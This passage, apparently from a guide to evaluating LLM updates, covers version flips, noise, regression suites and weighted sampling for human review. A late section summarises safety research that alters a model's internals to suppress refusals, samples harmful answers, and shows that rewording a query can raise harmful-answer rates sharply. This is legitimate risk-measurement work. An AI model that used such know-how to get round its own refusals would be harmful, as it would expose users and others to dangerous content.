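Knowing which prompts were hard for the old system helps predict flips on only some tasks. Sheng and Lu tested whether flips were concentrated among items where the old model had little confidence in its correct answer. On MMLU-Pro, a randomly chosen flip had a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen unflipped item 74 to 84 per cent of the time. On HumanEval, this happened 44 to 64 per cent of the time, and chance would give 50 per cent. A set of prompts that were hard for the old system may therefore miss many of the new one's regressions.

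### Separating flips from noise

Some flips are due to chance. Cacioli (2026, *Beyond the Mean*) ran Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 ten times on each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, and counted a change only if it exceeded an estimate of the models' normal variation. Qwen3 did better on 306 questions and worse on 254. The median change among these was nine attempts in ten, so luck can't explain most of them. On law questions, declines outnumbered improvements, although the overall score rose by 2.8 points.

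For an update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, Cacioli compared the results of ten attempts per question by each model with the usual method of taking one answer from each. The usual method marked 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them (25 per cent) showed no real change over ten attempts. It also missed 179 of the 425 real changes. The share of marked questions that changed only by chance may be higher than 25 per cent, because Cacioli's cutoff for a real change was lenient. A shift of two attempts in ten could count as real, but an unchanged model that succeeds half the time would shift by at least that much about half the time.

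A team can measure the noise by rerunning the old system as a control. The table shows the results in the worked example when the team runs B, and then A again, on all 10,000 prompts.

| Prompts, by A's first result | B fails | Unchanged A fails again |
|---|---|---|
| 500 failures | 200 | 300 |
| 9,500 successes | 300 | 200 |
| All 10,000 | 500 | 500 |

On a suite made of A's 500 failures, B appears to fix 60 per cent, but A itself passes 40 per cent when rerun unchanged. The suite can't show any of B's 300 negative flips, because they are all on prompts that A passed the first time.

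To find the flips, the team has to test prompts that A passed. If it draws 500 of those 9,500 prompts at random, B will fail about 16 of them. A will fail about 11 of the same 500 when it is run a second time. This difference is too small to distinguish from chance. By Miller's formula for separate samples, the team would need about 3,600 prompts per system to detect it reliably. Software would have to grade most of the responses, and people would read the apparent flips.

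Over all 9,500 prompts, B's 300 flips are only about 100 more than noise alone would produce. To identify them, the team should run both systems several more times on the 300 prompts and look for those that A usually passes and B usually fails.

The control should run at the same time as the new version. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider had silently changed its infrastructure, though ordinary variation in the model's output could also explain it. Either way, a team comparing a new model's results with Sonnet's from the previous day could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

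### Why a sanity check is one-sided

A *sanity check* is a small, quick check meant to expose gross faults. Husain and Shankar's *AI Evals* recommends spending 30 minutes on 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change. With 20 random outputs, the chance of seeing a fault at least once depends on how common it is:

| Share of outputs with the fault | Chance of seeing it in 20 outputs |
|---|---|
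| 30% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 1% | 18% |

If six of the 20 answers are blank, the team can stop the release without measuring anything more precisely. A clean result is much weaker evidence. A system that fails on 5 per cent of prompts will produce 20 clean answers 36 per cent of the time, and one that fails on 4 per cent will do so 44 per cent of the time. An update that reduces failures from 5 to 4 per cent therefore makes a clean result only about 1.2 times as likely.

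By the rule of three, the team needs about 60 random outputs with no failures to rule out a failure rate above 5 per cent. That result puts an upper bound on the new version's failure rate, but it doesn't show that the new version is better than the old one, which might have passed the same check.

Requiring a check to find no faults makes sense only for faults that should almost never occur, such as blank answers or replies in the wrong language. If any failure counted, a system with a 5 per cent failure rate would pass a check of 60 outputs only about one time in 20. The team should decide which faults will stop a release before it reads the outputs, or it may be tempted to excuse whatever it finds.

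### How regression suites wear out

**Training on the stored cases.** Developers may train a model on the stored failures, or adjust its instructions until those cases pass. Suppose a system passes 95 per cent of its stored cases about misread tables, but only 70 per cent of new ones. The stored cases would greatly overstate the improvement. To detect this, the team can set aside some failures of each kind before work on the fix begins, and test the system on them only at the end. With about 33 held-out cases and 33 used for the fix, the team would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap as large as 95 against 70. The held-out cases also become less reliable as a test if developers keep making changes in response to the results, so the team has to replace them periodically.

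**Saturation.** A suite that a system always passes can still reveal a regression, but it can't show improvement. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review company that was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests used short, single-step tasks and didn't capture the model's gains on longer ones, so the company developed new tests. Husain and Shankar advise running saturated tests less often or retiring them, especially when they are expensive. They would still check for serious failures, such as a legal assistant disclosing confidential information, before every release. A cheap software check can also stay in the suite indefinitely.

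A test suite built when most customers asked about billing won't show much about a product that now mainly helps them write contracts. Anthropic warns that automated tests can create false confidence when they don't match real use. Teams can address this by adding a fixed number of recent, randomly drawn outputs to every review. These can reveal new uses and new kinds of failure, which the team can then add to the suite. Husain and Shankar suggest reviewing at least 100 fresh traces in each cycle of two to four weeks.

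A system can fail a test because the expected answer is outdated or faulty. If a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, a correct answer will fail a test written before the change. Other tests are wrong from the start. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench, in part because the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991. After an Anthropic researcher fixed several such problems and ran the model with less restrictive software around it, the score rose to 95 per cent. Anthropic says that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken.

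A team that uses an AI model to grade outputs on its regression suite may later replace that model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search query. Newer versions got some cases wrong that older versions had judged exactly as people did, and one of the two grading prompts produced many more of these regressions than the other. A team that changes its grader should therefore also regrade the old system's outputs with the new one.

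Every change to the suite makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. The team can restore the comparison by running the previous version of its system on the revised suite.

### Blocking a release or tolerating some flips

The strictest policy is to block any release that fails a stored case. Users notice when something that used to work stops working, and Yan and colleagues point out that regressions can break other software that depends on a model's output. A strict rule also prevents a team from explaining away a failure shortly before a deadline.

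The main practical objection to blocking a release after any failure is noise. Suppose a suite has 100 cases, and an unchanged system passes each one 99 per cent of the time. The rule would block that system 63 per cent of the time. If the team runs each case three times and blocks the release only when a case fails at least twice, it will block the unchanged system about 3 per cent of the time. But this second rule would miss half of the cases on which the success rate had fallen to 50 per cent.

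A ban on all negative flips could also block a much better system. Yan and colleagues note that a team can avoid flips by copying the old model, but then it gains nothing. Xie and colleagues first required no flips in training, then relaxed this to a fixed limit because zero flips was hard to guarantee. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies the same kind of constraint when developers let an existing model decline to answer, a change that could otherwise make it fail on questions it used to get right.

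The best policy depends on how much harm a failure causes. Husain and Shankar suggest reporting one pass rate for checks that should block a release and another for problems the team can tolerate. A single recommendation of a lethal dose should stop a release until someone has investigated it, even if the next two runs are correct. For a clumsy sentence or a missing heading, the team can set a limit on flips, using the old system's rerun to allow for noise.

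Developers can also reduce the number of flips. Yan and colleagues trained an image classifier to imitate its predecessor, giving extra weight to images the predecessor had classified correctly. Flips fell from 6.4 to 2.4 per cent of images, while the error rate hardly changed (30.3 against 30.5 per cent). Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10 per cent of requests back to the old model. Accuracy clearly improved in only one of the three updates they reported in detail, by 1.8 points on a test of 164 problems. This method also requires the team to keep both models running.

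In the worked example, B has no advantage on average, but the team might still release it if it is cheaper or if the failures it fixes matter more than the ones it introduces. Someone has to read the new failures as carefully as the old ones to judge which matter more.

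## Combining random and failure-focused samples

A team can get both a list of failures to fix and an unbiased estimate of the failure rate from a single review. The review can include far more suspect outputs than a simple random sample would, as long as every output has some chance of being selected and the team knows that chance.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

An output's *inclusion probability* is its chance of ending up in the sample. If the team gives suspect outputs a higher chance than others, it can undo the imbalance by letting each reviewed output stand for several. An output with a one in five chance of selection counts as five outputs, and one with a 1 in 95 chance counts as 95. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952, does this with the formula

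R = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

where R is the estimated failure rate, N is the number of outputs in the population, and the sum runs over the reviewed outputs. For output i, yᵢ is 1 if it is a failure and 0 if it is not, and πᵢ is its inclusion probability. The estimate is unbiased because a failure enters the sample with probability πᵢ and then adds 1/πᵢ to the sum, so on average it adds exactly 1.

Suppose software flags 500 of 10,000 outputs as suspect. The team draws 100 flagged and 100 unflagged outputs at random for review.

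| | Outputs | Reviewed | Weight (1/πᵢ) | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 100 | 5 | 40 | 200 |
| Unflagged | 9,500 | 100 | 95 | 1 | 95 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 200 | | 41 | 295 |

Pooling the 200 judgements without weighting them gives a failure rate of 20.5 per cent, about seven times too high. The weighted estimate is 295 failures in 10,000, or 2.95 per cent.

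This is a *stratified sample*, because the team draws separately from defined groups and reweights the results by the groups' true sizes. Its standard error is

√(Σ Wₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ)

where Wₕ is group h's share of the population, pₕ its failure rate and nₕ the number of its outputs that people review. Here the standard error is 0.98 percentage points, against 1.20 for 200 outputs drawn at random from the whole population. (The formula treats the draws as independent, which slightly overstates the error when people review much of a group.) The random sample would also contain only about six failures, compared with 41 in the stratified one.

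The same method can estimate the overall failure rate even when a review began with the worst cases. If a team has already read the 300 outputs with the lowest automatic scores and found 200 failures, each of those outputs has a weight of 1 because it was certain to be selected. The team then draws 300 of the other 9,700 at random. If six of these are failures, they represent about 194 failures among the 9,700, and the estimated total is 394, or 3.94 per cent of all 10,000 outputs.

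### Dividing the judgements between groups

About 94 per cent of the variance in the first example comes from the unflagged group. Its failure rate is low, but the group is 19 times as large as the flagged one, so a small error in its rate affects the overall estimate more than a large error in the flagged group's rate.

*Neyman allocation*, the standard rule for minimising the error, sets the number of reviews in each group in proportion to Wₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), the group's share of the population multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. This product is 0.0245 for the flagged group and 0.0945 for the unflagged one, so the team should review about 41 flagged and 159 unflagged outputs.

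| Flagged and unflagged outputs reviewed | Standard error (points) | Failures found on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 190 (in proportion to size) | 1.03 | 6 |
| 41 and 159 (optimal) | 0.84 | 18 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.98 | 41 |
| 190 and 10 | 2.99 | 76 |

With the optimal split, 200 judgements give an estimate as precise as about 400 random ones would. But a team that also wants failures to study may reasonably prefer the even split, which yields more than twice as many failures with a small loss of precision.

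The optimal split is hard to calculate because it depends on the failure rates the team is trying to measure. A small pilot review can mislead, because if it finds no failures among the unflagged outputs, the formula allocates no more reviewers to them.

The automatic grader's confidence could also guide sampling. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this on existing human judgements, including verdicts on whether the cited evidence supported the answers of 19 question-answering systems. They hid the judgements, revealed about a quarter of them using each sampling method, and compared each method's estimate with the full result using mean squared error, the average squared difference between the two.

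Dividing outputs into ten groups by automatic score, then sampling from each group in proportion to its size, was worthwhile. On three sets of human preferences, samples that ignored the score had squared errors 7 to 62 per cent higher.

Splitting the judgements unequally between groups was riskier. When Liu and colleagues used the grader's confidence to decide the split, the squared error fell for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 49.5 per cent, but rose by 71.7 per cent for one system. The grader had rated that system's highest-scoring answers as almost certainly supported, so the rule cut that group from 25 judgements to five, although people had found only 77 per cent of those answers supported.

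Pilot reviews had mixed results too. A compromise between the pilot's recommended split and the grader's split did better than the grader's split alone for 17 of the 19 systems, but in only one of eight tests on the preference data. Liu and colleagues recommend that teams without relevant past judgements start with five to ten score groups and sample each in proportion to its size. This is sensible for measuring a rate, but it supplies few failures to study.

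### Weighted comparisons of two systems

To compare systems A and B, the team draws prompts, has people judge both systems' outputs on each one and applies the same weight to both. The estimated difference in failure rates is

D = (1/N) × Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)/πᵢ

where aᵢ is 1 if A fails on prompt i and bᵢ is 1 if B does. Weighting removes the bias from one-sided selection, but the team should still flag prompts using both systems' outputs. In the worked example with two equally good systems, each fails on 500 of 10,000 prompts and they share 200 of those failures. The table shows the standard error of D when the team reviews 300 prompts, assuming in the second and third rows that the software flags every failure and nothing else.

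| How the team draws 300 prompts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.41 |
| 150 of A's 500 flagged prompts, 150 of the rest | 1.37 |
| 150 of the 800 prompts flagged for either system, 150 of the rest | 0.57 |
| As above, but the flags miss a quarter of the prompts on which only one system fails | 1.08 |

All four designs correctly give an average difference of zero. But flagging only A's failures is hardly more precise than random sampling, because B's separate failures remain scattered among thousands of unflagged prompts. Flagging both systems' failures cuts the error by more than half, although much of that gain disappears if the flags miss some of the failures.

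Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2012), in *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, derived the best probabilities for a comparison. They wanted to maximise the chance of detecting a real difference with a fixed number of human labels. With a large sample, the best rule is to draw each input x with probability proportional to

p(x) × √E[(ℓ_A − ℓ_B − Δ)²]

Here p(x) is how often the input occurs in ordinary use, ℓ_A and ℓ_B are the two models' losses on it (in the simplest case, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one), and Δ is the true difference in their average losses. E is the average over the answers that might be right. The rule tends to select common inputs on which one model is likely to be right and the other wrong. Nobody knows Δ or the right answers in advance, so the researchers estimated them from the models' predictions. Poor estimates make the method less efficient, but the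 weights still correct the result in large samples if every input has a non-zero chance of selection.

On spam filtering and two number-prediction tasks, the method needed 70 to 90 per cent fewer labels than random sampling to identify the better of two models just as often. When the researchers tested it on two models made to be equally good, it did not wrongly find one better too often. Simpler versions that chose examples only by how much the models disagreed did almost as well.

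Savings on this scale are less likely for generated text. If two spam filters give an email the same label, they are both right or both wrong, so a human label can't show which filter is better. Two chatbots rarely give identical answers, and different answers may be equally good.

More accurate estimates for each system don't guarantee a better choice between systems. Liu and colleagues compared the grader's split with the proportional one at 250 judgements per system. The grader's split had the lower squared error for most systems, but it identified the best of the 19 in 97.2 per cent of trials, compared with 99.1 per cent for the proportional split. At 100 judgements per system, the grader's split led to the wrong choice in 14.2 per cent of trials and the proportional split in 10.1 per cent.

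The reason lies partly in how errors combine:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Var is the variance of an estimate, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two estimates tend to be too high or too low together. Pairing helps because these shared errors cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. Across all pairs of systems, most of the extra error under the grader's split came from a loss of covariance, but between the winner and its closest rivals, larger errors in the individual estimates contributed more than that loss. A team choosing between two systems should therefore design the sample to estimate the difference between them.

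All these methods carry some risk of choosing the wrong model. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) analyses a setting in which models can decline to answer, and shows that any procedure guaranteed to choose correctly, whatever the unread labels are, must read almost all the labels.

### Active testing

*Active testing* gives every item its own selection probability and can update the probabilities as labels come in. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, proposed this procedure:

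1. A second model, called a *surrogate*, predicts how badly the tested model will do on each unlabelled item.
2. The procedure draws one item at random, giving items with a higher predicted loss a higher chance.
3. A person labels the item, and the researchers may retrain the surrogate on the new label.
4. After M labels, the procedure calculates a weighted average of the losses.

The item drawn at step m gets the weight

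v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

where N is the number of items in the pool and q is the probability with which the procedure drew that item from those remaining. If all the remaining items were equally likely, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. An item drawn with twice that probability gets a weight of about a half, as long as M is small compared with N.

On the simpler image datasets, active testing needed roughly a quarter as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes, it needed about half as many. When Kossen and colleagues left out the weights, the estimates clearly overstated the models' error.

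The choice of surrogate mattered a great deal. In one test with little training data, using an image classifier's own uncertainty to choose which items to label worked worse than random sampling. The best surrogate in that test was a random forest, a simpler kind of model. It made different mistakes from the classifier, so it could expose errors the classifier was confident about without having to be more accurate overall. Likewise, a team choosing which of a chatbot's outputs to flag for human review should avoid relying on that chatbot's own confidence.

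### Correcting an automatic score

The methods so far use automatic scores to choose what people judge. *Prediction-powered inference*, introduced in 2023, also puts the scores into the estimate. Software scores every output, people judge a random sample, and the estimate is

R = h + b(s_all − s_sample)

where h is the failure rate people found in the sample, s_all is the rate the software found in all outputs, s_sample is the rate it found in the sample, and b controls how much the estimate relies on the software. Suppose the software marks 8 per cent of all outputs as failures and 9 per cent of a sample of 300, while people mark 6 per cent of the sample. The sample evidently contains slightly too many suspect outputs. If b is 1, the estimate falls from 6 to 5 per cent.

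Setting b to 1 can make the estimate less precise than ignoring the software altogether. Suppose the true failure rate is 5 per cent, and the software catches 400 of 500 failures but also rejects 400 good outputs. With 300 human judgements, the standard error is 1.26 points without the software and 1.28 with b at 1. The best value of b here is about 0.49, which lowers the standard error to 1.00.

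*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) measures such gains by *effective sample size*, the number of human-judged outputs that an ordinary estimate would need for an equally narrow confidence interval. In this example, it is about 477. The paper also cautions that an interval is valid only if the sample size is fixed in advance, so a team can't keep adding judgements until it likes the result.

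Stratified sampling would give the same standard error, 1.00, without any correction. The team would divide the outputs into those the software rejected and those it accepted, then sample each group in proportion to its size. Correcting for the score would not change the resulting estimate, because every output within a group has the same score.

Liu and colleagues found nearly the same thing with real judgements and graded scores. When they sampled from ten score groups, even the best possible linear correction, calculated using every human verdict, reduced the squared error by only 1.00 to 5.27 per cent. The correction is more useful for a random sample that people have already judged.

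*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) combines such a correction with a separate selection probability for each item. Liu and colleagues tested a later version of the method, adapted to a fixed pool of outputs. It was more accurate than the same procedure with uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 question-answering systems, but more accurate than plain stratified sampling for only four. It controls only the expected number of judgements, and it went over budget in about 48 per cent of runs. For most teams, plain stratified sampling is probably the better place to start.

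Automatic scoring may also cost enough to affect the plan. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives rules for when to buy an expensive rating as well as a cheap one. If the errors in the cheap ratings are too large compared with the variation in the expensive ones, the best policy is to buy the expensive rating every time.

### Failures too rare for the pool

These methods can find only failures that are in the pool, and even a pool as large as the one Williams and colleagues used probably won't contain the rarest ones.

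*Importance sampling* makes rare failures more common by changing how the inputs or outputs are generated, then corrects for the change by counting each failure as p/q failures, where p is its probability under ordinary conditions and q is its probability under the altered ones.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this to estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one query. They altered the model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, then sampled answers from the altered model. Suppose 50 of 500 sampled answers are harmful, and the original model was 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original model is then 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers sampled from the original model would have about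 a 5 per cent chance of including any harmful ones.

The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the altered model must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original could. Angell and colleagues ensured this by methods such as blending the two models' predictions. Another model judged which answers were harmful, so its mistakes carry over into the estimates. People could judge the answers instead for a few especially important queries, since reading 500 answers is feasible.

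Two models can look equally safe until they are sampled many times. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave only their most likely answer, each responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful queries. After 10,000 samples per query, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent of the queries and Qwen to 63.9 per cent. The risk also depends on how a query is worded, so an estimate for one wording is weak evidence about the topic as a whole. For a question about spreading xenophobia, a simple rewording raised the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully from about one in a million to 19 per cent.

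Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often random inputs would make a model produce one chosen token, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They gave each method about 65,000 runs of the model and checked the estimates against more than four billion random inputs. Importance sampling was the most accurate. Extrapolating from the model's internal activity, without finding any failures, was less accurate but still better than random sampling.

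The test was highly artificial. The models had only one, two or four layers, and the inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens. Importance sampling also has to find some inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because such inputs may be practically impossible to find.

Jones and colleagues use a small test to forecast how likely the worst query in a much larger pool is to produce a harmful behaviour. They convert each test query's probability p of producing the behaviour to a score, −log(−log p). They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores are, fit a straight line, and extend it to the larger number of queries.

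When the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, their forecasts of the worst query were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. The researchers assume that future queries will resemble the test queries, which is reasonable for ordinary users whose habits change slowly, but less so for attackers who adapt to the model. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful output, which leaves out other ways of giving the same dangerous information.

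### Missing outputs and large weights

Weighting cannot correct for leaving out outputs that had no chance of selection. DiffUse, for example, always picks the output nearest the centre of each cluster, so the others have no chance. If a team leaves out conversations with attached files, its estimate applies only to conversations without them. A team can safely exclude items only when it already knows their results, as when two spam filters give an email the same label and the team needs only the difference between the filters.

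A very small chance of selection causes a different problem by making the estimate vary widely from sample to sample. Suppose the team in the first example reviews 190 flagged outputs and only ten unflagged ones, so each unflagged output has a weight of 950. If the true failure rates are 40 per cent for flagged outputs and 1 per cent for unflagged ones, about 90 per cent of such samples contain no unflagged failure and give an estimate of around 2 per cent. Most of the others contain one, which adds 9.5 points and raises the estimate to about 11.5 per cent. The estimates average out to the true rate of 2.95 per cent, but very few individual samples give an estimate close to it.

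To prevent this, Kossen and colleagues set a minimum selection probability for every item. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes a rule that averages the targeted probabilities with those of a simple random sample. If the two count equally, every item keeps at least half the chance of selection it would have in a random sample, so its weight is at most twice what it would be there.

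The usual confidence interval can also be much too narrow. Even when the sample is split 100 and 100, about 37 per cent of samples will contain no unflagged failures. The formula then assumes the unflagged group has no failures at all and gives an interval of roughly 1.5 to 2.5 per cent, which excludes the true rate. Liu and colleagues found that, for one system under the grader's split, a nominal 95 per cent interval contained the true value only 85.5 per cent of the time. When a group has few or no failures, the team should at least calculate that group's upper limit separately, using the rule of three or the Wilson interval.

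Weighting also multiplies reviewers' mistakes. In the first example, one unflagged failure accounts for 95 of the 295 estimated failures. If the reviewer was wrong about it, the estimated rate should be 2.00 per cent, not 2.95. A second person should therefore check every unflagged failure and some of the unflagged outputs that passed.
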